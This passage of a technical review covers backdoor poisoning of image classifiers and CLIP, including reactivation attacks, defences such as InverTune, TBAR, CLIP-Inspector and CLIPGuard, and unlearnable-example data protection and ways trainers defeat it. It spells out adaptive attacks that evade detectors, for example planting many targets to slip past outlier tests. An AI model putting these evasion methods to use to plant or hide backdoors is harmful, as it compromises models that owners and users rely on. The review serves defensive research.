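An operator who expects the black-box attack can add new random noise to every submitted image, so that the attacker can't easily tell whether a score improved because of the latest change or because of the noise. Zhu and colleagues tested this on four cleaned image classifiers. With noise of up to 1% of the pixel range, the classifiers had an average accuracy of 91% and the attack still succeeded 81% of the time. With noise of up to 5%, accuracy fell to 68% and the attack success rate to 65%, so the added noise reduced accuracy more than it reduced attack success. They describe the attacks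 at the higher noise levels as failed, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Noise should help even less against a transfer attacker, who sends no queries while searching.

Others have since repeated the black-box attack on image classifiers. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) introduced a pruning defence called IMS and tested it on traffic signs. The attacker had unlimited queries and could compute a separate change for each image. IMS kept the ASR below 50% in half of the cases. It was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM and slightly more vulnerable than SAU. However, the model recognised the attacked images correctly about equally often with all three defences, so SAU apparently made it harder to steer the model to the attacker's target but no harder to cause errors.

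Zhu, Wei and colleagues designed their own defence, BI-BAU, to resist reactivation. It aims to undo the step that installed the backdoor while disturbing everything else as little as possible. The owner doesn't know the trigger, so BI-BAU generates substitutes for it. It searches for small changes to clean images that make the poisoned model misclassify them but leave them recognisable to the model under repair. It then trains the model under repair to classify the changed images correctly, and repeats the process as that model improves. Some additional terms favour changes that exploit the difference between the poisoned model and the current one, and others protect the weights that matter most for clean images.

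On CIFAR-10, BI-BAU held the query-based attack to an average of 5.8% and retuning to 12.5%, close to the 1.5% and 10% for the models trained with the real trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 84.2%. However, Zhu, Wei and colleagues used different settings for the backdoor attacks that are hardest to separate from normal features, and an owner would not know which kind they were facing.

They also tried an adaptive attacker who trains the poisoned model to place triggered images among real images of the target class, much as BadCLIP does. BI-BAU still kept both forms of reactivation below 10%, but accuracy dropped from 92% to 75%. They acknowledge that an attacker who entangles triggered and real images even more tightly might defeat the method.

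Their test on CLIP used a ViT-B/32 image encoder and 50,000 clean pairs. After CleanCLIP, retuning on a few poisoned samples brought an ordinary patch backdoor back to an ASR of 42.7%. BadCLIP did not need reactivating, since its ASR was still 92.1% after CleanCLIP. BI-BAU kept the ASR low for both backdoors, before and after retuning. The patch backdoor's return supports the view that CleanCLIP removes backdoors only superficially, but the test does not replicate the attack by Zhu and colleagues, because retuning changes the model's weights and their attack changed only the trigger.

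The 42.7% was also not compared with a never-poisoned model, the control that Min and colleagues used for retuning. Even CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to ignore the real trigger went back to 70.8% for one of the ten attacks.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) includes such a control for backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to a large model to adapt it. After cleaning, the ASR was 0%, and one pass over five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. The average loss during that pass was 0.40 for the cleaned model and 2.27 for a base model that had never had the backdoor, so the cleaned model started much closer to the backdoored behavior. The same measurement on a never-poisoned CLIP would show how much of the 42.7% was left over from the original backdoor and how much was newly learned.

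## Finding the trigger and removing only the backdoor

Fine-tuning on clean pairs changes much of the model, because the owner doesn't know which part needs changing. Several newer defences first look for the backdoor, by inferring its target or reconstructing a pattern that acts like the trigger, and then train the model to ignore that pattern. This takes far less clean data, but an attacker can try to mislead the search, and a defence that searches in the wrong place repairs very little.

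### From errors to neurons in three steps

*InverTune* introduced a method of the same name for an owner who has the model's weights but no poisoned data and no idea what the target is. It begins by looking for a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change *r* that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible:

$$
r^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert r\rVert\leq\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{k\neq y}\,u(x+r)\cdot v_k-u(x+r)\cdot v_y\Big]
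$$

Here *u*(*x*) is the embedding of image *x*, *y* is its correct category, *v* with subscript *k* is the caption embedding for category *k*, and *δ* limits the size of the change. The formula doesn't favour any particular wrong category. In a clean model, the category that attracted most of the errors differed from run to run. In a backdoored model the errors collect at the target, because the backdoor has made it the easiest wrong answer. InverTune therefore picks the category whose share of the predictions grows most:

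$$
t=\arg\max_{k}\big(P_{\text{perturbed}}(k)-P_{\text{clean}}(k)\big)
$$

A model with a BadCLIP backdoor targeting "mushroom" assigned 6 of 50,000 unaltered images to that category and 48,623 of the perturbed ones. Other attacks gave a weaker signal. With WaNet, which slightly warps the image, the share of "mushroom" rose by 26.4 percentage points and that of "agaric", a kind of mushroom, by 26.0. With BadEncoder, which attacks only the image encoder, "mushroom" rose by only 4.2 points, but the category with the next-largest gain rose by 0.6.

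The second step reconstructs a trigger for the suspected target. It consists of a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which determines where and how strongly the pattern replaces the original picture:

$$
\tilde x=m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x
$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. InverTune adjusts *p* and *m* to minimise

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}=-5\log P(t\mid\tilde x)+0.5\,\lVert u(\tilde x)-u(x)\rVert+\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(\tilde x,x)\big)+0.01\,\lVert m\rVert_1
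$$

The first term is small when the model confidently assigns the altered picture to the target. The other terms keep the embedding close to its original position, the picture visually similar to the original (SSIM is a standard measure of this), and the mask small.

The reconstructed pattern doesn't have to look like the attacker's trigger as long as it has the same effect. For BadCLIP, it worked on 89.7% of images, compared with 98.4% for the original trigger. Two runs on a model without a backdoor produced patterns that worked on only 0.06% and 0.17% of images. This baseline, which the CLIP reactivation experiments lacked, suggests that the search exploits the backdoor.

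In the third step, InverTune compares the network's activations with and without the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers that react unusually strongly, divides their neurons into two groups by how much they react, and keeps the more reactive group, *C*. In a ResNet-50, the trigger changed the average activations in the last of the four stages by 138%, against 14% to 18% in the others. InverTune then trains only the selected neurons, with the loss

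$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}}=\sum_{i\in C}\big(a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde x)\big)^2+\beta\,\big(u(x)\cdot v_y-u^{P}(x)\cdot v_y\big)^2
$$

where *a*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i* and the superscript *P* marks the poisoned model before tuning. The first part teaches the neurons to react to a triggered picture as they do to the plain one. The second keeps each clean picture as close to its caption as before. Without it (*β* = 0), clean accuracy collapsed to 0.12%. At the default of 0.5 the backdoor almost disappeared, and at 1.75 the model kept another 1.75 points of accuracy but also an ASR of 10.7%.

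The tuning step needs only 64 clean images, but the whole procedure uses 50,000, a tenth as many as the competing defences received in the same tests. It takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card.

### The result against BadCLIP

On a ResNet-50, InverTune reduced BadCLIP's ASR from 98.36% to 0.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. These reductions, 97.87 and 3.07 points, are for BadCLIP alone, although the paper's abstract presents them as averages over several attacks. With other image encoders, the ASR was just as low, but the transformers lost about twice as much accuracy.

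| Encoder | ASR, no defence | ASR, CleanCLIP | ASR, PAR | ASR, InverTune | Clean accuracy before and after InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.36% | 75.17% | 17.78% | 0.49% | 58.32% → 55.25% |
| ResNet-101 | 83.17% | 42.53% | 1.17% | 1.00% | 59.17% → 55.76% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.90% | 80.33% | 18.14% | 0.09% | 66.78% → 59.80% |
| ViT-B/32 | 99.23% | 79.36% | 76.37% | 0.17% | 60.97% → 54.83% |

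InverTune's 50,000 images come from ImageNet, which is also the classification benchmark, while the other defences used captioned web photographs. This overlap could inflate its clean accuracy, but InverTune also did well on COCO retrieval. The share of triggered images with a caption about the target in their top ten results fell from 99.3% to 0.7%, while ordinary retrieval accuracy fell by less than two points.

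After InverTune's repair, the target, "mushroom", was among the model's ten best guesses for only 2.6% of BadCLIP's triggered ImageNet images and 3.4% of those with blended noise. Xun and colleagues had found the target in the top ten for nearly half of blended-noise images after CleanerCLIP. The top-ten results are better evidence of removal than the ASR alone, which counts only the model's first guess. But the evaluation doesn't include an attacker who alters the trigger afterwards or retunes the repaired model, so it can't rule out the kind of remnant that the reactivation studies looked for.

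Reconstructing the trigger was necessary. When the third step used the universal perturbation from the first step instead, BadCLIP's ASR was still 54.3%. With ordinary adversarial changes aimed at "mushroom", it was 33.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with a theorem in the same paper that the universal perturbation is "functionally equivalent" to the trigger. The theorem assumes that moving along the backdoor's direction is the most efficient way to raise an image's similarity to any wrong caption, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. In the experiments, the perturbation and the trigger had similar effects on the output, but the perturbation could not replace the trigger for repair.

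### Triggered images form their own cluster

*InverTune* found that triggered images form a cluster of their own, even though BadCLIP's optimisation pulls them towards real photographs of the target. The first evidence was a t-SNE plot, which reduces the embeddings to two dimensions and can exaggerate the gaps between groups. The measurements behind it are more convincing. At most 0.10% of triggered images were nearest to the target class, about what chance would give with 1,000 categories, and the trigger had moved the embeddings only 4% to 6% closer to it. The figures were similar for a plain noise patch and for SIG, the wave pattern.

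However, the triggered images were close to the caption for the target category, "mushroom". In a sample of ten categories, triggered images from the other nine had a cosine similarity of about 0.23 to 0.24 with the "mushroom" caption and only 0.08 to 0.14 with their own captions.

This can be true even though Liang and colleagues' linear probe assigned 99.1% of BadCLIP's triggered pictures to "banana". A linear probe divides the entire space among its categories, so it must assign even a remote cluster to one of them. This cluster could lie on the banana side of every boundary without being near a single picture of a real banana. The experiments also used different targets and separately trained models. The probe result is therefore weaker evidence of merging than it first appeared.

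A separate cluster helps the model's owner, because if triggered dog images were embedded among the mushroom images, a repair that moved them out would risk moving the mushroom images too. The separation also suggests that a better attack would close the gap between the two groups, as BadCLIP++ is designed to do.

### Attackers who know about InverTune

The paper tests two attackers who know every detail of the method. Both try to defeat its second step by training a trigger that is hard to reconstruct. The first combines this aim with BadCLIP's usual objective. The second drops the usual objective while designing the trigger and relies on the later poisoned training to make the trigger work.

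| Attacker | ASR before repair | ASR of reconstructed trigger | ASR after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined objective | 98.58% | 95.77% | 0.13% |
| Anti-reconstruction only | 99.34% | 63.51% | 0.01% |

The second result is more informative because it shows that a partly successful reconstruction can be enough. The first attacker hardly adapted. InverTune's reconstruction worked better on this backdoor, which was designed to resist it, than on ordinary BadCLIP (95.8% against 89.7%), perhaps because the anti-reconstruction term had a weight of only 0.002.

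Neither attacker tried to hide the target, although InverTune depends most on identifying it correctly. When InverTune was deliberately given a wrong target, the repair still worked with "agaric", leaving an ASR of 1%, but it left 49.4% with "maillot", the third-ranked suspect, and 78.9% with "bee", chosen at random. An attacker who made the model's errors concentrate on a class unrelated to the real target would therefore keep most of the backdoor.

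InverTune looks for the attacker's target among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, but CLIP accepts any text, so an attacker could also choose a target that isn't on the list. The paper argues that such a target will usually have a close relative on the list, as "mushroom" has in "agaric". That is plausible for common objects but much less so for the name of a company or a particular person, and the paper doesn't test such a target.

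An attacker could also violate the assumption of a single target by planting several backdoors, and there is some evidence on how repair handles this. With two BadCLIP backdoors, both targets appeared at the top of the list, and one round of repair reduced them to 0.6% and 2.2%. With four, the first round left three of them above 20%. A second round brought all four below 2.5%, and the two rounds together lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. However, the owner has to know that a second round is necessary. These tests also gave every backdoor a fixed target. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger sends each category to a different wrong one, so the errors may not concentrate on any single category.

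### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

An owner who already has the trigger can skip the search for neurons. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* introduced a method called TBAR, which treats the backdoor as a direction in the space of all the model's weights. To find the direction, the owner trains the poisoned model a little further on triggered images paired with captions about the target. This strengthens the backdoor, and the change in the weights shows which way "more backdoor" lies. The owner then goes back to the poisoned model and moves it the opposite way:

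$$
\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau
$$

θ_b stands for the poisoned weights and θ_{b+t} for the weights after the extra training. The factor α sets how far to move the weights, and the owner chooses it using a small validation set.

Subtracting the backdoor's direction would ruin the model if that direction also carried ordinary knowledge. The method therefore assumes that clean and triggered behaviour are "disentangled", meaning that a change along this direction affects triggered images but not clean ones. The paper supports this by splitting the total weight change since pre-training into a backdoor part and a remainder. Over a broad range of strengths, each part had nearly the same effect on its own kind of image (triggered or clean) with or without the other.

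TBAR is closely related to gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the triggered pairs. If the extra training were one plain gradient step with learning rate *η*, the estimated direction would be −*η*∇*L*. Subtracting this direction, scaled by *α*, would add *αη*∇*L* to the weights, which is a step of gradient ascent. The methods differ over longer runs. Gradient ascent raises a loss that has no upper limit and can move the weights in directions unrelated to the backdoor, whereas TBAR learns its direction by ordinary training and then moves the weights in a straight line. With the real trigger, one or two passes of gradient ascent matched TBAR, but further passes often caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

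#### With the real trigger and with a substitute

The main tests used 1,500 triggered pairs. If the owner doesn't have the trigger, TBAR instead uses the small pattern that the detector DECREE searches for. The owner adds this pattern to clean images, sees which ImageNet category the model predicts, and uses that category as the target. Each cell below gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

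| Encoder and trigger | Poisoned model | TBAR, real trigger | TBAR, reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, noise patch | 84.5% (61.7%) | 0.4% (59.3%) | 0.3% (60.3%) |
| ViT-B/32, blended noise | 99.7% (61.4%) | 0.1% (60.5%) | 0.9% (55.6%) |
| ViT-B/32, warp | 93.1% (61.3%) | 0.1% (60.1%) | 0.6% (56.9%) |
| ViT-L/14, noise patch | 99.9% (74.9%) | 0.1% (74.2%) | 15.3% (74.3%) |
| ViT-L/14, blended noise | 99.9% (74.8%) | 0.2% (74.3%) | 1.2% (73.7%) |
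| ViT-L/14, warp | 99.8% (74.8%) | 0.2% (74.1%) | 0.0% (74.4%) |
| ViT-L/14, BadCLIP | 99.97% (74.8%) | 0.1% (72.7%) | no reconstruction |

With the real trigger, TBAR removed even BadCLIP on the larger encoder, where CleanCLIP left an ASR of 73.6%. Gradient ascent did slightly better, with an ASR of 0.02% and accuracy half a point higher. So knowing the trigger seems to matter more than the choice between the two methods. TBAR does better when the trigger is only an approximation. On blended noise, gradient ascent with DECREE's pattern left an ASR of 76.4% on the small encoder and 99.9% on the large one.

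The owner can't tell from the substitute trigger when to stop increasing *α*. The real trigger's ASR kept falling after the substitute had stopped working, so the developers kept increasing *α* for about ten more steps, as long as clean accuracy stayed above a chosen limit. Zero success with a reconstructed trigger is therefore poor evidence that the real one no longer works. Subtracting too much might also make the trigger push pictures away from "banana". The ASR would then be zero even though the model was still reacting to the trigger.

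When the trigger is unknown, an attacker can defeat TBAR with an existing attack, BadCLIP, which evades DECREE. This is why the last cell in the table has no figure. However, InverTune did reconstruct a working trigger for BadCLIP, and an obvious experiment would be to give that trigger to TBAR.

The paper's closest example of an adaptive attack is BadMerging, which optimises its trigger to survive when the weights of several models are combined. Given the real trigger, TBAR reduced BadMerging's ASR to 0.14% or less, even though such a backdoor might have left too faint a mark on the weights for subtraction to work. But BadMerging was not designed to defeat TBAR. An attacker with that aim would try to store the backdoor in weights that the model also needs for ordinary knowledge, so that subtracting the backdoor damages that knowledge.

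Another experiment supports the idea that the direction encodes a response to the trigger. The developers estimated it on a model trained on ImageNet and subtracted it from models trained on other datasets with the same trigger. This worked even when the trigger had a different target, reducing the success rate of a patch attack on SUN397, a dataset of scenes, from 91.2% to 1%. For blended noise, the same transfer left a success rate of 5.1% and lowered accuracy by 12 points, so in that case the backdoor was poorly separated from what the model uses for its normal task.

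### Inspecting a prompt-tuned model

Some backdoors leave CLIP's encoders untouched. In prompt tuning, a developer keeps the encoders frozen and adapts CLIP to a task by learning the wording around the category names. CoCoOp, a version of prompt tuning, adds a small network that generates part of the prompt for each image. The other BadCLIP attack, by Bai and colleagues, hides the backdoor in this network. The trigger barely changes the image's embedding, but it changes the prompts and so the caption embeddings. A detector that examines only the image encoder therefore finds nothing wrong.

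Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, search for a trigger for every candidate category *c* in turn:

$$
\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq 4/255}\;-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[\ell_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\ell_k(x+\delta)\Big]
$$

where ℓ is the cosine similarity between the image and the tuned caption for a category, and *D* is a set of 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidates. No pixel may change by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels. If one category is much easier to reach than the others, with a higher ASR and a lower loss, the inspector flags the model. The default threshold is two standard deviations above the mean score.

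Jindal and colleagues correctly classified 47 of 50 models, missing two of the 40 with a backdoor and wrongly flagging one of the ten clean ones. On a clean model for Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, the easiest category to target reached an attack success rate (ASR) of about 34%, whereas the target of a backdoored model reached 95%. So with changes this small, general vulnerability to adversarial examples doesn't explain the result.

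The reconstructed trigger can also be used to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning on images that contain the trigger, with their correct labels, reduced the average ASR from 84.4% to 6.1% and barely changed accuracy. The ASR was still 64.6% after fine-tuning on clean images alone, 52.7% with random noise in place of the trigger, and 47% with a trigger reconstructed for the wrong category. Most of the benefit therefore comes from finding the right trigger.

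The list of 50 candidates always contained the true target. This is more reasonable here than for CLIP in general, because a customer who ordered a classifier knows its categories. But the outlier test also assumes that few of them are targets. Suppose *m* of *n* categories share one high score and the rest share one low score. Each high score then lies

$$
z=\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m}}
$$

standard deviations above the mean. With 50 categories, a single target gives 7, ten targets give exactly 2, and eleven give 1.88, which is below the threshold. An attacker who could plant that many backdoors would no longer stand out, and the experiments don't cover that case.

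The adaptive attacker that Jindal and colleagues did test tries to defeat the reconstruction of the trigger. After planting the backdoor, this attacker trains the model to give correct answers whenever the trigger is slightly wrong, so that only the exact pattern works. This reduced the attacker's own ASR from about 99% to 64%. Jindal and colleagues report that the inspector still found eight of ten such backdoors. They excluded one because the reconstructed trigger worked on less than half of the images, but the same rule would exclude a second, leaving seven. On ImageNet, the reconstructed trigger worked 98.8% of the time and the attacker's own only 71.7%. Training against random variations of the trigger evidently did not disable the variations that a deliberate search can find.

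### Screening the input instead

An operator who can only query a closed model can't retune neurons or subtract weights, but can still screen each image before trusting the answer. Screening blocks the trigger but leaves the association in the model, so anyone who runs the same weights without screening still has the entire backdoor, as does any later system that reuses the encoder. Screening can achieve erasure only in the weakest sense, a changed output, and only for screened requests.

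A filter may be all a company needs to protect its own service, and the company can replace it without risking damage to the model. But a filter is nearly useless to a private person whose face and name are linked in a public model, because someone who wants to use the link will not install it.

Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, screen images by changing the text. They ask a language model for two kinds of prompt about each category. One describes the category's shape, colour and other features. The other adds an irrelevant sentence, such as "A photo of a goldfish" followed by a remark about a city street. For an image with embedding *u*, the detector computes

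$$
\Omega(x)=\sum_{k}\big(u\cdot \bar v_k^{\,\text{desc}}-u\cdot v_k^{\,\text{rand}}\big)
$$

where the first *v* is the average embedding of the descriptions of category *k* and the second is the embedding of the prompt with the irrelevant sentence. A clean image usually fits real descriptions better than irrelevant ones. A triggered image should care less about the difference, because a simple pixel pattern has a learned link to the target but little other meaning. The detector rejects images whose Ω falls below a threshold. It needs only the image and text embeddings, so it can work through an interface that returns them.

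The natural adaptive attack is a trigger that carries more of the target's real meaning. Liang and colleagues came close to testing this with BadCLIP++, which pulls triggered images towards both photographs and descriptions of the target. BDetCLIP was much less reliable against BadCLIP++ than against a noise patch.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy try to save the image instead of rejecting it. Their defence, CLIPGuard, divides the picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time, and measures how far the embedding moves. In the cells with the largest shifts, a segmentation model outlines candidate regions. CLIPGuard then paints over each region *s* with plausible background, giving a new image *x̂*ₛ, and computes

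$$
\text{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\lVert u(\hat x_s)-u(x)\rVert+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(u(x)-u(\hat x_s)\big)\cdot v_j
$$

The sum runs over the *k* captions that best matched the original picture. A region scores highly if removing it moves the image's embedding far and weakens its match with those captions. CLIPGuard replaces regions that score above a threshold. With an 8 × 8 grid, this took 0.16 seconds per image on a low-resolution dataset and 0.95 seconds on a higher-resolution one.

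For BadCLIP, the ASR fell from 98.2% to 3.3% on STL-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and from 98.8% to 2.1% on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 6.9 and 3.3 points, respectively. Some loss is hard to avoid because the region that most influences the embedding of an ordinary banana photograph is probably the banana, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish an important object from a trigger.

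The defence doesn't require an attack to have a single target, and it also reduced the average success rate of all-to-all attacks from 87.4% to 5.8%. But some of the results are odd. Before any defence, the poisoned models were only 53% to 62% accurate on the ImageNet subset, even though its creator chose ten categories that are easy to classify. In the comparison on BadCLIP, PAR has the same figure on both datasets (30.40%), as does CleanerCLIP (19.87%), and Singh and colleagues had already published 30.4% for PAR. The comparison with other defences therefore needs repeating.

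CLIPGuard's main assumption is that the trigger is compact, so that covering one small region disturbs it. An adaptive attacker would spread the trigger out until no single region mattered much. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't test a trigger designed to do this, but they report that the ASR of a blended trigger fell from 99.4% to 5.9% on the ImageNet subset. That is surprising if the pattern covers the whole picture, and they don't explain how painting over a few regions removes it.

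## Protecting images and captions from being learned

The defences so far serve a model's owner, who worries about what strangers have put into the training data. People who post captioned photographs online may also want to stop strangers from training on them. Before posting, they can alter the photographs so that people see no difference but a model learns very little from them. Researchers call such data unlearnable examples. The adaptive opponent here is the unauthorised trainer, who chooses the network, the training method and any preprocessing after the photographs are public.

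### A shortcut that replaces the content

Neural networks tend to learn whatever features most easily predict the right answer. If every dog photograph in the training data carries a similar faint pattern, a network can lower its loss by detecting the pattern without learning what dogs look like. It then fails on ordinary dog photographs, which lack the pattern.

The original method, from 2021, is error-minimising noise. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, write its objective as

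$$
\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]
$$

where *x* is an image, *y* its label and *δ* the noise added to it. The network *f* with weights *θ* is a surrogate, which the owner trains as a stand-in for the unknown trainer's network. The loss *ℓ* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. The limit *ε* is usually 8/255, so no colour value changes by more than 8 of 255 levels. The owner trains the surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise to lower the surrogate's loss further, and repeats. An attacker who wants to fool a finished model does the opposite and adjusts the noise to raise the loss.

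Making an image easier to classify protects it because a network learns only while it has error left to correct. If the network gives the correct label a probability *p*, training pushes that label's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. In an invented example with ten categories, an untrained network gives "dog" a probability of 0.1, so the push is 0.9. Once the noise alone has raised the probability to 0.99, the push is 0.01, a ninetieth of what it was, and the network may not have learned anything about dogs yet. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements that fit this account. The weights of networks trained from scratch on effective unlearnable examples moved very little.

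The protection can be very strong against a trainer who does nothing to counter it. In tests by Dang and colleagues, a ResNet-18 reached 92.4% accuracy when trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 19.9% when trained on protected ones (random guessing would give 10%).

### Captions are harder to protect than labels

Some protection methods assign each category a fixed pattern and add it to every image in that category. Image-caption pairs have no categories, so there is no basis for choosing a pattern. Error-minimising noise can still work in principle, because the data owner can generate it using CLIP's contrastive loss instead of a classification loss.

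Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* and found that it protected small datasets poorly. They attribute this to the variety of captions. In CIFAR-10, 5,000 training images share the label "dog", so one noise pattern can link all of them to that label. Captions are scattered across the embedding space, so the noise has to link each image to a different point, which is much harder for a network to learn than one pattern per label.

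Their own method, Multi-step Error Minimization (MEM), therefore changes the caption too. It puts three or five extra words at the front and optimises them together with the image noise:

$$
\min_{\delta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\Big[\min_{f}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta,\;c\oplus t)\big)\Big]
$$

Here *c* is the caption, *t* is the group of added words (the text trigger), ⊕ joins the two, *f* is a surrogate CLIP model and 𝓛 is the contrastive loss. Because the data's owner controls both the image and the caption, the noise and the trigger can move towards each other. The result resembles a backdoor planted by the owner, except that the aim is to make the model useless on pairs without the trigger.

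The owner again alternates between training the surrogate and changing the data. Before adjusting the noise, the owner shuffles the captions within a batch but leaves each trigger with its own image. A picture of a dog may now have a caption about a beach. Only the trigger is still paired with the right image, so the noise becomes tied to the trigger instead of the caption.

The trigger starts as a repeated "the" or "a". To improve it, the owner estimates how much the loss would change if a word with vector *e* gave way to one with vector *e*′:

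$$
\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}
$$

This ranks the whole vocabulary without running the model once for every word. The owner then tests only the most promising candidates and stops when the loss falls below 0.01.

### Retrieval after training on protected pairs

Liu and colleagues tested MEM on Flickr8K, Flickr30K and COCO, three collections of photographs with five captions each. They trained CLIP models from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder and measured how often a correct caption appeared among the ten best matches for an unaltered test image.

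| Protection | Flickr8K | Flickr30K | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 46.5% | 65.1% |
| Noise that raises a trained model's loss | 12.9% | 36.7% | 63.8% |
| Error-minimising noise, images only | 13.8% | 9.6% | 1.7% |
| MEM, three words | 4.1% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| MEM, five words | 3.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Random order | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

MEM is clearly the best protection on the two smaller collections, but on COCO, image noise alone did as well as the three-word version by this measure. Liu and colleagues suggest that captions lie closer together in a large dataset, which makes them easier for the noise to target. If that is right, the text trigger adds less as the dataset grows. Their COCO training set has about 414,000 pairs, roughly a thousandth as many as OpenAI used for CLIP, so it is hard to know whether the trigger would help at CLIP's scale.

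With five-word triggers, the median rank of the correct caption on COCO was 1,883, compared with 5 without protection and 3,419 for a random order. A lower rank is better, so the models had still learned a little despite the protection. The abstract's description of the protected results as "nearly half of random guessing" refers to this median rank and doesn't mean that the models did worse than random.

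MEM also worked on networks other than the surrogate. The median rank on Flickr30K rose from 10 to 404 for ResNet-101 and from 9 to 343 for ViT-B/32. (The paper labels these results as three-word triggers, but its ResNet-50 figures for both Flickr datasets match the five-word version.)

The optimised triggers can look strange. One COCO caption began "Conde matsu grinding", followed by the original words about a man and two dogs. Liu and colleagues also limited the search to replacements proposed by BERT, a language model, which gave the more natural opening "There he saw". This weakened the protection somewhat, lowering the median rank on COCO from 1,705 to 1,356.

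#### Faces and names

The most realistic test used PubFig, which contains 58,797 photographs of 200 public figures. OpenAI's CLIP had already learned many of them, so Liu and colleagues renamed them. They protected the photographs and captions using a pretrained ResNet-50, then fine-tuned OpenAI's models on the protected data for ten passes. The results show how often the correct match ranked in the top ten.

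| Image encoder | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, unprotected | Fine-tuned, MEM with three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.6% | 80.7% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 3.3% | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |

The protection worked almost perfectly on both ResNets but failed completely on ViT-B/32. The paper calls its efficacy there "reduced", which considerably understates the failure. Five-word triggers hardly helped, at 91.3%.

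MEM held up on a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch and on a pretrained ResNet-101, so neither the architecture nor the pretrained weights alone can explain the failure. A trainer could have learned nearly every new name just by choosing a different encoder, without knowing that the photographs were protected.

### How a trainer restores learning

A trainer who suspects that data is protected can try other methods besides changing the encoder. The results below are all for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise. The purification result comes from *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2023).

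| Countermeasure | Study | Protected data, ordinary training | Protected data, countermeasure | Unprotected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong augmentation (UEraser) | Dang and colleagues | 19.9% | 86.1% | 92.4% |
| Adversarial training | Dang and colleagues | 19.9% | 88.6% | 92.4% |
| Purification learned from house numbers | Jiang and colleagues | 21.2% | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Pretrained starting weights | Li and colleagues | 16.4% | 61.8% | 84.1% |

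Augmentation, which randomly distorts the training images, works because the shortcut is a faint and precise pattern. A change of colour or shape can ruin the pattern while leaving a dog recognisable. The result depends on which distortion is used. Jiang and colleagues reached only 25.3% with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, but 93% by converting the images to greyscale. The noise evidently depends heavily on colour. Greyscale would remove information that CLIP needs, since many captions mention colours.

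In adversarial training, the trainer adds a small change *r* of their own to each protected image *x̃*, chosen to hurt the network as much as possible:

$$
\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon'}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde x+r),\,y\big)\Big]
$$

The small changes that adversarial training makes to images can mask the faint protective pattern, so the shortcut stops being reliable, but they are too small to make a dog look like a ship. Dang and colleagues needed changes only half as large as the protective noise. With adversarial training, their ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 88.6% on protected images and 88.2% on ordinary ones, so the protection did not reduce accuracy under this method. But adversarial training on the protected data was slower, averaging 5.3 hours across six networks, compared with 0.7 hours for ordinary training.

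Purification removes the protective noise before training starts. Jiang and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy images into clean ones. They added enough random noise to mask the protective noise, then had the model remove both while keeping the picture close to the protected version. With a model trained on 10,000 other CIFAR-10 images without labels, accuracy rose to 93.1%. Those images were the benchmark's test set, which may inflate the result slightly. But a diffusion model trained only on photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, still restored accuracy to 89.3%.

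This is a serious problem for owners, who can alter their own photographs but not other people's. Purification also doesn't require a diffusion model. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) used a variational autoencoder and improved on adversarial training by about 6% on CIFAR-10.

Pretrained weights help because a network that already responds to fur and ears can learn "dog" about as easily as it learns the shortcut. When Li and colleagues tested this by replacing more and more of the pretrained layers with random ones, accuracy after training on protected images fell steadily. Dang and colleagues had found something similar. When they froze the early layers of a network trained on clean images and trained the rest on protected ones, the later layers learned much more of the real content.

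Starting from pretrained weights gives the weakest recovery in the table, 61.8%, but this is common practice, so a trainer gets that recovery without trying to defeat the protection. Other protections were less effective. With Transferable Unlearnable Examples, a method meant to work even when the training method changes, the pretrained network reached 82.7%, almost the same as on unprotected data.

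### The missing tests on image-text training

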